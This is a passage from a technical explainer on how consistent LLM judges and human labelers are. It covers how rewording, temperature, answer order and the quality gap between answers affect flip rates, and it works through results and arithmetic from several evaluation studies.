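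The agreement score is the share of items on which a judge gives the same decision under both wordings. One minus this score is the paraphrase flip rate, except that unreadable outputs also count as disagreements. Bellibatlu and colleagues take the agreement score and subtract the share of items on which the judge gives the same decision when an unchanged prompt is repeated. For example, Llama 3.3 70B gave the same factuality decision on 95.2% of items when the prompt was reworded and on 100% when it was repeated, so its result is −0.048. A negative result means the judge was less consistent under rewording than under repetition.

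| Task | Items | Judges included | Average result | Average with no bar on repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | 19 | −0.181 | −0.158 |
| Factuality | 250 | 24 | −0.057 | −0.057 |
| Preference | 130 | 20 | −0.045 | −0.042 |
| Relevance | 250 | 24 | −0.034 | −0.039 |

This subtraction gives the excess disagreement from the previous section with the opposite sign. A result of −0.045 could therefore come from a complete reversal on 4.5% of comparisons or from a shift of about 0.21 in choice probability on all of them. Complete reversals probably account for most of it, because at least half of the judges repeated 98% or more of their preference verdicts.

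The coherence result is the largest, but much of it comes from the rating scale. A five-point scale has more boundaries between ratings, so a small shift in judgment is more likely to cross one. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average went from −0.181 to −0.074. Two-answer tasks have the opposite weakness, since a judge's confidence in its choice can drop sharply without a flip.

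With enough data, a test against zero would detect even a trivial effect of wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also test whether the loss exceeds 0.02, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. They group the judges by developer, because three sizes of the same Qwen model are not independent evidence. The test finds a loss above 0.02 for coherence and factuality, but not for the two comparison tasks.

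The result for preference is borderline. The average loss is more than twice the threshold, but it comes from only seven developers, whose models differ a good deal. The printed p-value of 0.042 matches the uncorrected value implied by the published average and standard error. Correcting for four tests would double it to about 0.083, which is above the usual 0.05 level. A separate analysis, which resampled the source questions and kept the judges fixed, put the average preference loss between 0.040 and 0.066. The loss from rewording is therefore probably more than 0.02 for these particular judges, but it is uncertain whether the same holds for judges from other developers.

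The preference results do not support ranking individual judges. The loss ranged from none measurable for one DeepSeek judge to 0.131 for Llama 4 Scout, but 13 of the 20 judges had too little data to detect an effect as small as the one they showed. The preference calculation also uses only one order of the responses, so it can't show whether the effect of wording depends on that order.

### Whose repeats enter the baseline

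The baseline needs repeats of both wordings, because repeating only one can give an excess with the wrong sign. Other details show that JudgeSense repeated both, although its main description misleadingly refers to issuing one template a second time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the relevance task, repeat agreement was 0.685 under one wording and 0.893 under the other, and the baseline of 0.789 is their average.

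Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret results with a repeat agreement below 0.90, which excludes 11 of the 98 results, six of them for coherence. They acknowledge that this threshold is not neutral, because it selects results by one of the two numbers in the subtraction. Without the threshold, the coherence loss shrinks and the relevance loss grows slightly, but the conclusions stay the same.

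Their reason for the bar is that an inconsistent judge has less agreement left to lose. With two possible answers, lack of room can't be the main problem. The largest possible loss occurs when a judge picks x with probability p under one wording and 1 − p under the other. If r is the repeat agreement, the agreement between wordings is then 1 − r, and the loss is

r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1

A judge with a repeat agreement of 0.90 could therefore lose up to 0.80, far more than any judge actually lost. The better reason is that random errors shrink the gap between wordings, just as they shrink the gap between orders.

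The measured loss can depend heavily on the baseline. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, a layer of software that sent the items in batches of 50 and did not let them set the temperature. On the preference task, repeat agreement fell from 0.965 to 0.881, and the loss from rewording shrank from 0.081 to 0.012. They read this as noise hiding the judge's sensitivity to wording. For someone who will only use Haiku through that harness, though, the smaller loss is the relevant figure, and the more pressing problem is that the judge's answers change on 12% of comparisons when the same instruction is repeated.

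### Lower temperature, fewer flips, more dependence on wording

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured how temperature changes the effect of wording. They had Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 pairs of answers under 48 wordings, in both orders, with four repeats of each combination. Their wording component is the average squared distance between the judge's probabilities under one wording and its average probabilities over all wordings. With 48 wordings, this nearly equals the excess disagreement between two randomly chosen wordings, after averaging over both orders.

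| Qwen3.6-27B | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between single verdicts under different wordings | 57% | 71% |
| Disagreement between repeats | 35.4% | 0.6% |
| Wording component, uncorrected | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Wording component, corrected for chance | 0.011 | 0.054 |

After correction for chance, the judge's dependence on wording rose almost fivefold when the temperature was lowered, although the raw figures made it appear less sensitive. The uncorrected component did not show the change because the loss of chance variation happened to offset the growth in the wording effect. With 48 wordings and four repeats, chance adds 47/384 of the repeat disagreement to the uncorrected component, or 0.043 at temperature 1 and less than 0.001 at temperature 0.

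Lowering a judge's temperature can reduce the raw flip rate but increase the excess. Suppose that on 95% of pairs a judge picks x with probability 0.7 under both of two wordings, and on the other 5% it picks x with probability 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under the other. At temperature 1, the two wordings give different verdicts on 42.5% of pairs, but repeats already disagree on 42.3%, so the excess is only 0.2 points. If the judge always chooses its more probable verdict at temperature 0, the chance flips disappear and the verdict reverses on all of the 5%, so the paraphrase flip rate and the excess are both 5%.

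Lowering the temperature can also remove a wording effect, as it would remove labeler F's order effect. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, the reversals outweighed such cases, so wording effects increased overall at lower temperatures. They found the increase again on 320 new items and with 24 new wordings, and a smaller one in a second model, Gemma 4 31B. JudgeSense results at temperature 0 may therefore overstate how much wording matters for the same judge at a higher temperature, even though its verdicts would flip more often there.

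The same correction can reverse a comparison between judges. On 50 items with six wordings and four repeats, the uncorrected wording component was 0.025 for Qwen3.6 and 0.019 for Gemma 3. The corrected values were 0.005 and 0.018, so Gemma was apparently more sensitive to wording. The reversal is fairly secure for those 50 items, but the interval for the difference just includes zero when it accounts for the choice of items.

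Feng and colleagues also checked their method by giving different labels to identical copies of a prompt and analyzing the verdicts as if the wording had changed. The true effect was zero, but with two repeats the uncorrected component for Qwen was 0.041. The corrected estimate was −0.005.

### The withdrawn first version of JudgeSense

The first version of JudgeSense tested three judges, all from Anthropic. Besides using the inverted instruction, it always put the correct answer first in the two comparison tasks. Most judges had perfect agreement between wordings in this setup, but a judge that always chose the first answer would have produced the same data as one that read both answers carefully.

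The current version shows each pair in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first answer gets only 50% accuracy, which reveals the bias. Its choices still don't change when the instruction is reworded, so a low paraphrase flip rate is not evidence against position bias.

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of JudgeSense, along with several of its conclusions. That version reported that rewording made no difference to factuality judgments and that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. The later version, with 25 judges, shows a clear loss on factuality and about as much variation between judges as between tasks. It also drops the claim that the newest models were the least consistent. Summaries of JudgeSense may describe either version, so it is worth checking which one they use.

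### Paraphrase as a baseline for stronger framing

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether loaded descriptions change language models' decisions more than ordinary rewording does. The models decided moral dilemmas, medical priorities, court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. One set of descriptions stressed particular values, and another made one option more vivid. For each set, the study also measured flips under a plain paraphrase of the same part of the text.

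| Model | Value-laden description | Its paraphrase baseline | Vivid option | Its paraphrase baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 36.3% | 21.4% | 8.6% | 11.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.2% | 21.5% | 14.0% | 14.0% |

Value-laden descriptions changed 15 to 26 percentage points more decisions than paraphrasing did. Vivid descriptions changed no more than paraphrasing, so without the baseline a reader might have blamed vividness for flips that any rewording would produce. (The average flip rate of 28.6% in the abstract equals the figure for Llama alone. The average for these three models, over all the types of framing, is 27.6%.)

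Hwang and colleagues describe the paraphrase baseline as instability independent of framing. It combines chance flips with the effects of ordinary rewording, so it answers a different question from a repeat baseline. For single verdicts, let p0 be the probability of the model's usual choice under the original text, pp its probability under the paraphrase, and pf its probability under the loaded description. Subtracting the paraphrase flip rate from the framing flip rate gives

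(2p0 − 1) × (pp − pf)

If paraphrasing and framing each lower the probability of the model's usual choice from 0.9 to 0.7, the difference between the two drops is zero, although both changed the model's behavior. The difference measures only how much more the loaded description lowers that probability than the paraphrase does.

The study also sampled each model repeatedly, which allows a more direct comparison. It counted a flip as large if the choice probability moved by at least 0.15. For Qwen, large flips accounted for 36.4 of the 47.2 percentage points in the flip rate under value-laden descriptions, and 17.8 of the 21.5 under paraphrase. Vividness and paraphrase had equal total flip rates, but vividness produced slightly more large flips (13.2 points compared with 10.1), so it may still have a small effect.

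The value-laden descriptions may not preserve the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". The second description omits that the ideology is harmful, which could reasonably affect a decision about whether to remove the post. A language model rated the rewritten cases highly for preserving the facts, and its ratings generally tracked those of human raters. But the average rating can be high even if some pairs aren't equivalent, so some of the extra flips may be sensible responses to a different case.

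### Altering the text being judged

Researchers can also keep the instruction fixed and change the text being judged, but this makes sense only if the change is irrelevant to the criterion. For example, typing errors should not affect a judgment about which of two people a passage stereotypes, but they are a fair reason to prefer one essay over another.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* added typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation to 3,822 passages. It collected only one clean label per passage as a baseline, so some label changes could be due to chance. This is less of a concern for the three open-weight judges, which always chose the most probable token and so should vary little by chance. With typing errors in about 30% of words, Llama 3.1 8B changed 10.7% of its labels. It changed 240 labels from neutral to biased and only two from biased to neutral, a split that chance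 alone would not produce.

GPT-5.4, by contrast, changed 1.7% of its labels under the same typing errors, with 30 changes towards bias and 24 away from it. Its flip rate was also 1.7% when only punctuation and capital letters changed, and 2.1% when all three kinds of noise were combined. Chance variation would produce nearly equal counts and a rate that barely depends on the amount of noise, but so could small effects in both directions. A second run on the clean text would help to distinguish these explanations.

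### How much comes from the scoring method

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven language models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Scoring methods that compare the probabilities of fixed answers or accept only an exact match can mark a correct answer wrong when a new template leads the model to word it differently. When they had a language model judge the answers instead, performance varied much less between templates and the ranking of the models was more stable. These judgments also agreed closely with those of human annotators.

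The experiment concerns models that answer questions, and it uses judges as the remedy. It does not test whether a judge changes its verdict when someone rewords the judge's own instruction.

The argument does apply to judges in one respect, because software has to extract a verdict from the judge's text. In JudgeSense's relevance test, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the requests, which concerned medical questions. Among the rest, the software could not read 32.7% of its outputs under one wording and 12.2% under the other. Its apparent loss of 0.158 therefore reflects the format of its answers more than its judgment of the passages, and Bellibatlu and colleagues do not treat it as evidence about wording. Feng and colleagues likewise set aside a result for Claude Haiku 4.5 in which 82% of the outputs were invalid.

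Refusals need separate treatment because a rewording can change whether the judge answers at all. Bellibatlu and colleagues leave refused items out of the agreement score and report them alongside it. Counting a refusal as a third verdict would give a perfect score to a judge that refused everything. Leaving refusals out avoids this problem but limits the score to the items the judge was willing to answer. Sonnet's agreement between wordings could be from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on how it would have decided the relevance items it refused.

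Unreadable answers cannot explain most of the JudgeSense results. On the coherence task, no judge produced more than 1% unreadable output, yet the average loss was 0.181. On the preference task, Mistral's Magistral Small produced no unreadable output and lost 0.112. If a judge always gives one of the two permitted answers, A or B, there are no paraphrased answers for strict matching to miss.

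## How the quality gap changes every metric

The same labeler can score well on one set of pairs and badly on another, because its labels flip more often when the two responses are close in quality. The choice of pairs affects repeat flip rates, position consistency and positional preference scores. A simple model shows how large the effect can be.

### A model with a gap and an order bias

The order-term model from *BayesJudge* needs only two numbers for each pair. Let d (2θ in the earlier notation) be how much better the labeler finds x than y, and let b (2β) be the labeler's bias towards the option shown first. The choice probabilities are then

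p1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(d + b))

p2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − b))

An unbiased labeler picks x with probability 0.50 when d = 0, 0.88 when d = 2 and 0.98 when d = 4. A negative b means the labeler leans towards the last option.

With these probabilities, the earlier formulas give the following values. The repeat flip rate is the average for the two orders, and the excess is (p1 − p2)².

| Order bias b | Gap d | Position consistency | Repeat flip rate | Positional preference score | Excess |
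|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.46 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.002 |

Every metric improves as the quality gap grows, even though the labeler stays the same. The biased labeler has a consistency of 0.95 on pairs with a gap of 4, while the unbiased one has only 0.79 on pairs with a gap of 2. Someone who tested the two labelers on different sets of pairs could easily mistake the biased one for the better one. The repeat flip rate falls just as steeply, which fits the high rate Yagubyan found with closely matched answers.

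Position consistency is exactly 0.5 when the quality gap equals the size of the bias. The labeler is then equally likely to pick either option in the order that works against its preferred one, so the two verdicts agree half the time regardless of its choice in the other order. With a smaller gap, position outweighs the labeler's preference and consistency drops below 0.5. The *BayesJudge* estimate for Claude Haiku 4.5 corresponds to b = −4.7. On the model's assumptions, Haiku would reach a consistency of 0.5 only on pairs where it would pick its preferred summary 99% of the time without the bias.

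A judge that answers with a single token at temperature 0 flips its verdict exactly when the gap is smaller than the bias. This is because temperature divides both d and b, so as it approaches 0, only the signs of d + b and d − b matter. The order flip rate is therefore the share of pairs whose gap is smaller than the bias, which depends on the test set as much as on the judge. Labeler D could be such a judge, tested on a set where 42% of the pairs had gaps smaller than its bias.

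### Easy pairs can hide an order bias

When the gap is large, the choice probability is already close to 1, so the bias can change it only slightly. A bias of 1 separates the two choice probabilities by 46 percentage points when d = 0 but by only 4 when d = 4.

A large quality gap between two answers can almost completely hide a labeler's order bias. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare Vicuna-13B's answers to 80 questions with those of two other models. Against ChatGPT, a close rival, Vicuna won 51.3% of comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second, and the order flip rate was 46.3%. Against Alpaca-13B, a much weaker model, Vicuna won 92.5% in both positions, and the flip rate was 5.0%.

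More data can compensate for a larger quality gap, but the number of pairs needed rises quickly. The typical chance error in a positional preference score is √(repeat flip rate / number of pairs). For a labeler with b = 1, the score reaches twice its chance error after about 7 pairs with a gap of 0, 20 pairs with a gap of 2, or 125 pairs with a gap of 4.

A weak judge can have a high order flip rate even when the two models differ greatly in quality. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rate was 82.5% for Vicuna against ChatGPT and 52.5% for Vicuna against Alpaca, the more unequal pair.

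### A gap that comes from the judge's own verdicts

Shi and colleagues found that position consistency rises with the quality gap for every judge on both their benchmarks. They plotted consistency against the candidate's win rate and described the curve as parabolic, with its lowest point where the two models were evenly matched. This fits the model above, but they calculated the gap and the consistency from the same verdicts, so part of the curve results from the calculation itself.

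Suppose a judge compares a candidate with the reference model on n questions, in both orders and without ties. The candidate wins W pairs in both orders and loses L pairs in both orders, and the other I pairs flip. Shi and colleagues count each flipped pair as half a win, which gives a win rate of (W + I/2) / n. They define the gap as the distance of this win rate from 1/2. Since n = W + L + I,

gap = |W − L| / (2n)

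Position consistency is (W + L) / n. The difference between W and L cannot exceed their sum, and so

gap ≤ position consistency / 2

Allowing ties does not remove this limit. A candidate with a win rate of 0.95 has a gap of 0.45, so the judge's consistency must be at least 0.90. At a win rate of 0.5, consistency can take any value. On a plot of consistency against win rate, every point therefore lies on or above a V with its lowest point at 0.5. A smooth curve fitted to these points will tend to look like a parabola even if quality has no influence on flipping.

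For example, suppose a candidate's answers are better than the reference on all ten questions in a task, and a judge picks them in both orders unless it flips. If no pair flips, the measured gap is 0.5 and the consistency is 1. If four pairs flip for reasons unrelated to quality, the measured gap is 0.3 and the consistency is 0.6. The answers are equally good in both cases. The flips lowered the measured gap, but someone reading the plot would conclude that the smaller gap caused the flips.

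The same problem affects the regressions. When Shi and colleagues predicted consistency on MT-Bench, leaving out the gap raised the unexplained variation by 25%, about as much as leaving out the judge's identity. On DevBench, the increases were 24% for the gap and 153% for the judge. Some of the gap's apparent influence must come from the built-in limit, but the published figures don't show how much.

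The gap also limits the positional preference score, whose absolute value can't exceed one minus the consistency and therefore can't exceed 1 − 2 × gap. However, leaving out the gap made predictions of this score on MT-Bench only 1.5% worse. How strongly a judge favors one position seems to depend much more on the judge than on the gap.

Shi and colleagues considered calculating the win rate from consistent pairs alone, which would remove the limit. They rejected this because it ignores the pairs that flipped, which are often close in quality. The objection is reasonable, but both versions measure the quality gap using the verdicts of the judge being tested.

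### Measuring the gap without the judge

An independent measure of the quality gap does not use the verdicts being tested. It could be the margin in a vote among people, the difference between expert raters' grades for the two responses, or the difference between a separate model's scores for them. The vote margin among several other judges would also work, though judges may make the same mistakes.

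Wang and colleagues also grouped their comparisons by the gap between the two answers' scores. GPT-4's verdicts often flipped when the gap was at most one point and were fairly stable when it was three or more. But the scores appear to be GPT-4's own ratings out of ten, which also determined its verdicts, so a smaller change in the ratings would flip a verdict when the gap was small. The paper's comparison of Alpaca with ChatGPT is better evidence, because the quality gap between those models does not depend on GPT-4's ratings.

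Brocai and Becker (2026) provide a much better test in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. They took 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and 200 student essays that human raters had graded from 1 to 6. Six judges compared pairs from each collection in both orders. Brocai and Becker used the human scores to measure the quality gap in each pair, then compared the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps to the quarter with the largest. The results for readability were as follows.

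| Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Closest quarter | Widest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.96 |

Every judge was more consistent on the pairs with the widest quality gaps, and the same was true for the essays. The judges did not influence the human scores, so the arithmetic that affects Shi and colleagues' curve cannot explain this result, which supports the direction of their finding. But these judges are fairly small and both collections come from education, so the size of the difference may not be the same for chatbot answers.

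Gemma 3 4B's consistency was below 0.5 even on the pairs with the widest quality gaps, and all of its readability flips favored the first text. It ran locally without random sampling, so chance can explain very little of this. Under the model, Gemma's order bias was larger than the quality gap on 91% of the closest pairs and 54% of the widest.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the quality gap by changing which models wrote the answers. Its benchmark, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the six answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Scores from a separate reward model varied less in the hard version, and a group of researchers took 42% longer per comparison on it.

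| Judge | Order flip rate, easy | Order flip rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |

All 13 judges flipped more often on the hard version, typically about three times as often. Claude 3 Haiku flipped more than Llama 3.1 8B on the easy answers but less on the hard ones, so their ranking depends on the test set. The style of Gemini's answers does not seem to explain the increase. When Feng, Wang and colleagues had another strong model write the hard answers, the flip rate of the judge they tested only changed from 38.8% to 38.6%.

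These rates include chance flips, which, under the model, also become more common as the gap shrinks. SAGE counts any change of verdict as a flip, including a change from a win to a tie. This may explain why Claude 3 Haiku was an exception on mathematics questions, where it flipped on 36.7% of the easy pairs and only 29.2% of the hard ones. When one model answers the same problem six times, its answers may often reach the same result, and a judge can consistently call two such answers a tie.

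Independent measures of the gap also have weaknesses. Votes depend on who casts them, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) argues that groups of annotators disagree widely on individual items. Margins from only a few voters are also unreliable. If 60% of people prefer x, three random voters will be unanimous 28% of the time, making a close pair look as lopsided as possible. Such errors group close pairs with wide ones, which makes the effect of the gap look smaller than it is.

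Coarse grades cause a similar problem. More than a quarter of the essay pairs had identical grades, and Brocai and Becker point out that such essays may still differ in ways too small for a six-point scale to capture. When they left those pairs out, all six judges were still more consistent on pairs two or more grades apart than on pairs one grade apart.

### The gap a labeler perceives

In the model, d is the quality gap the labeler perceives. An independent measure comes closer to the true gap, which can differ greatly from the perceived one. For example, a labeler that can't follow a proof may see little difference between a correct proof and a subtly wrong one.

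Norman and colleagues compared order flip rates on MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences, with those on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labeled for objective correctness. The median flip rate was higher on JudgeBench (0.17) than on MT-Bench (0.09), even though the true quality gap is large when one answer is right and the other is wrong. The table below also gives each judge's accuracy on JudgeBench.

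| Judge | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Accuracy, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |

On JudgeBench, more accurate judges tended to flip less often, with a rank correlation of −0.89 between accuracy and flip rate across all 17 judges in the comparison. This relationship is partly arithmetic. A judge that flips on a pair is right in only one of the two orders, so its average accuracy over both orders can be at most one minus half its flip rate. For GPT-4o-mini, that limit is 81%, but its actual accuracy is 67.6%, so it must also have chosen the wrong answer in both orders on some pairs, an error that no consistency metric can detect.

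Norman and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are more stable on harder items. A simpler reading is that the JudgeBench items were not hard for these two judges. Both could usually identify the correct answer, so the quality gap was clear to them. On MT-Bench, two good answers may differ only in style, so there may have been less of a gap to detect. The improvement is also uncertain, because a 2% flip rate on 350 pairs is only about seven flips, and each judge's drop from MT-Bench is slightly less than two standard errors. GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M2.7 also flipped slightly less on JudgeBench, by margins that chance could easily produce. There is stronger evidence that Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not get worse when most other judges did.

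A judge can also see little difference between two options, or prefer the wrong one, when the human preference is clear. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) took 23 pairs of AI systems that human votes separated by a clear margin and measured how many verdicts a judge needed to reproduce the human result reliably. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight of them. A judge called Luna never reliably reproduced the human result on 16 pairs, because its win rate was too close to 0.5 or on the wrong side of it.

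The reverse also happens, and it makes consistency on close pairs hard to interpret. For a judge that prefers longer texts, the gap between two texts that teachers find equally readable is wide if their lengths differ. The judge will pick the longer one in both orders, so its consistency on close pairs will be excellent even though it is responding to length rather than readability.

Something similar may explain the results of the two GPT judges in the readability test. GPT-5.4-nano was more consistent than GPT-5.4-mini on the closest pairs (0.72 vs. 0.66), but its overall ranking of the texts agreed less well with the teachers' ranking (rank correlation 0.69 vs. 0.83). Nano may have been responding consistently to differences that the teachers did not count. Mini had a stronger position bias, with 97% of its flips favoring the first text, compared with 61% of nano's. That bias would lower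 consistency most on the closest pairs.

### Comparing labelers at matched gaps

The simplest way to match the gaps is to give every labeler the same pairs, but average consistency still depends on the mix of gaps in the test set. If three quarters of the readability pairs came from the closest group and one quarter from the widest, nano would score 0.765 and mini 0.735. With the proportions reversed, nano would score 0.855 and mini 0.885. Neither judge is more consistent in general, so a comparison should report close and wide pairs separately.

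Published results often come from different test sets. If two studies measured the gap independently and on the same scale, an analyst can sort the pairs into groups by gap, calculate the metric in each group and average the groups with the same weights for both labelers. Suppose an unbiased labeler is tested on a set where 80% of pairs have a gap of 0 and 20% have a gap of 4, while a labeler with b = 1 is tested on the opposite mix. For simplicity, assume both labelers perceive the gaps correctly.

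| Labeler | Consistency on its own test set | Consistency with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased (b = 0) | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Biased (b = 1) | 0.84 | 0.67 |

The biased labeler looks better by 25 points in the raw figures, but the unbiased one does better with equal weights. Each group must be narrow enough that its pairs are comparable, and the analyst should never form groups from the scores or verdicts of the labelers being tested.

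The weights should reflect how developers will use the labeler. Feng, Wang and colleagues intended the easy version of SAGE to resemble ranking different models, and the hard version to resemble training, where a judge compares answers from a single model. A judge used for training needs to score well on close pairs, regardless of its average score.

Brocai and Becker argue that wide pairs deserve more attention when the aim is a ranking. In the usual model of pairwise choices, which is also used to fit rewards, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the size of the gap. A flip therefore has no effect on the log-likelihood when the two texts are equal, and is strong evidence of an error when they are very different. Their data support this argument: across 12 combinations of judge and collection, agreement with the human ranking correlated at 0.90 with consistency on wide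 pairs, but only at 0.25 with consistency on close pairs. Even Gemma 3 4B, which flipped on 78% of the readability pairs, ranked the texts about as well as nano.

The evidence for this is limited because the 12 points come from only six judges, each appearing twice. The argument also assumes that the items being ranked are well spread out. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more when a leaderboard compares leading models of similar quality, and many of the rankings people care about are of this kind.

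Fitting a curve for each labeler uses all the pairs without dividing them into groups. Let g be the independently measured gap, and let the log-odds of choosing x be

s × g + b when x comes first

s × g − b when x comes second

The slope s measures how strongly the labeler responds to real differences in quality, and b is its order bias. The ratio b/s is the quality gap, in units of g, that the order bias can cancel. Suppose g is a difference in essay grades, and one judge has s = 1 and b = 0.5 while another has s = 4 and b = 1. The second judge has the larger order bias and is less consistent on essays of equal quality (0.39 compared with 0.47). But its bias cancels only a quarter of a grade, while the first judge's cancels half a grade. On essays one grade apart, the second judge's consistency is 0.95 and the first judge's is 0.58.

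Real judges do not follow this curve exactly. On the closest readability pairs, where g is near zero, the formula predicts a consistency of about 0.5 or less, yet five of the six judges scored between 0.57 and 0.73. They evidently detected differences that the human scores do not capture. Adding a separate term for each pair to account for those differences improves the fit. Leaving it out makes both s and b too small by roughly the same factor, so the ratio b/s changes much less.

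## Human labelers: repeated choices and the true-and-error model

People also change their verdicts by chance, but the rate is harder to measure because they remember earlier answers, learn and get tired. Psychologists use repeated choices to separate a person's true preferences from random errors, and economists have a method that shows each person only one frame. Neither method measures the same thing as the order flip rate.

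### Why people's repeats are not independent

A person who sees a pair for the second time may remember their first answer and repeat it. For this reason, *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, measured position consistency for language-model judges but not for its human annotators.

Memory can create a false order effect. Suppose a person, like labeler N, picks x with probability 0.7 in either order. When a pair comes back in the same order, the person recognizes it half the time and repeats the earlier answer, so repeats disagree on 21% of comparisons instead of 42%. If the person never recognizes a pair after the options are swapped, verdicts in different orders still disagree on 42%. Subtracting the repeat baseline gives an excess of 21 points, although the order has no effect.

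People also change their minds. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, describes experiments in which some people reversed all 20 of their choices from one block of questions to another. If each answer were an independent draw with a fixed probability, a person would reverse any single choice at most half the time, so the chance of 20 reversals would be below one in a million. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018), in *TEMAP2.R*, add that people agree with their earlier answers more when less time has passed. So if the same-order repeats are a week apart but the two orders appear in one sitting, changes of mind will inflate the baseline and the excess will be too low.

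Practice and fatigue can also change a person's error rate during a session. Experimenters usually put other questions, called fillers, between the repeats. Fillers make an earlier answer harder to remember, but they also make the session longer and more tiring.

### A true preference plus errors

The true-and-error model assumes that a person truly prefers one option in a given frame but picks the other by mistake with probability e. The person might misread the question, forget part of it or press the wrong button. Birnbaum traces the idea to a 1971 paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic. True preferences can differ between people and change between sessions, but the model assumes they stay the same within a session.

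Two answers to the same question in one session then disagree only if exactly one of them is a mistake:

repeat flip rate = 2e(1 − e)

This rate does not depend on which option a person prefers, so a researcher can estimate e from a group whose members disagree with one another. In one of Birnbaum's hypothetical examples, 30% of people pick A both times, 50% pick B both times, and 20% switch, half of them in each direction. Overall, 60% of the answers are B. If every answer were an independent draw with a 60% chance of B, repeats would disagree 48% of the time, far more than the 20% in the example. Solving the formula for e gives

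e = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.20)) / 2 ≈ 0.113

The error rate is therefore about 11%, and about 63% of the group truly prefer B.

Now suppose people answer the question twice in each of two frames, and repeats disagree 20% of the time in both. If a person's true preference is the same in both frames, verdicts from different frames also disagree 20% of the time. If it reverses, they disagree 80% of the time, because they match only when exactly one is a mistake. When true preferences reverse in a share t of cases,

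disagreement between frames = 0.20 × (1 − t) + 0.80 × t = 0.20 + 0.60 × t

An observed disagreement of 32% gives t = 0.12 / 0.60, so true preferences reverse in 20% of cases.

Subtracting the repeat baseline would give an excess of only 12 points. The true-and-error estimate is higher because errors hide some of the reversals. A person whose preference reverses has choice probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11, and the squared difference between them is 0.60, whereas it would be 1 without errors.

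### How the assumptions can fail

The model assumes that preferences are stable within a session and that errors are independent of one another and less likely than correct answers. It predicts that people switch from A to B as often as from B to A, so repeated answers can contradict it. The model fails in another of Birnbaum's examples, where 25% of people switch one way and 5% the other. This pattern could arise if a group of people discovered a flaw in A partway through the session.

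The simplest version of the model assumes that everyone has the same error rate on every question. Variation in error rates matters little if it is unrelated to the reversals, but close pairs probably produce more errors and more reversals. Suppose half of the pairs are lopsided, with no errors and no reversals. On the other half, repeats disagree 40% of the time and true preferences reverse on 40% of pairs. Overall, true preferences reverse on 20% of pairs and repeats disagree 20% of the time, as in the earlier example. But verdicts from different frames disagree only 24% of the time, so the formula gives a reversal rate of less than 7%. Analyzing close and lopsided pairs separately would avoid this underestimate.

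The design of the repeats can also undermine the model. According to *Individual true and error model* (2020), the second version of a question may show the options in reverse order. This makes sense for other purposes, but it counts any order effect as error. Labeler D always gives the same answer to an identical comparison, yet would have an error rate of 30% under this design.

### Two choices between gambles

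Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca applied the model to 107 people from an earlier experiment by Birnbaum, Schmidt and Schneider. Each person answered both of these problems twice.

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 20% chance of $48, otherwise $4 | 10% chance of $96, otherwise $4 |
| Problem 2 | 80% chance of $96, otherwise $48 | 90% chance of $96, otherwise $4 |

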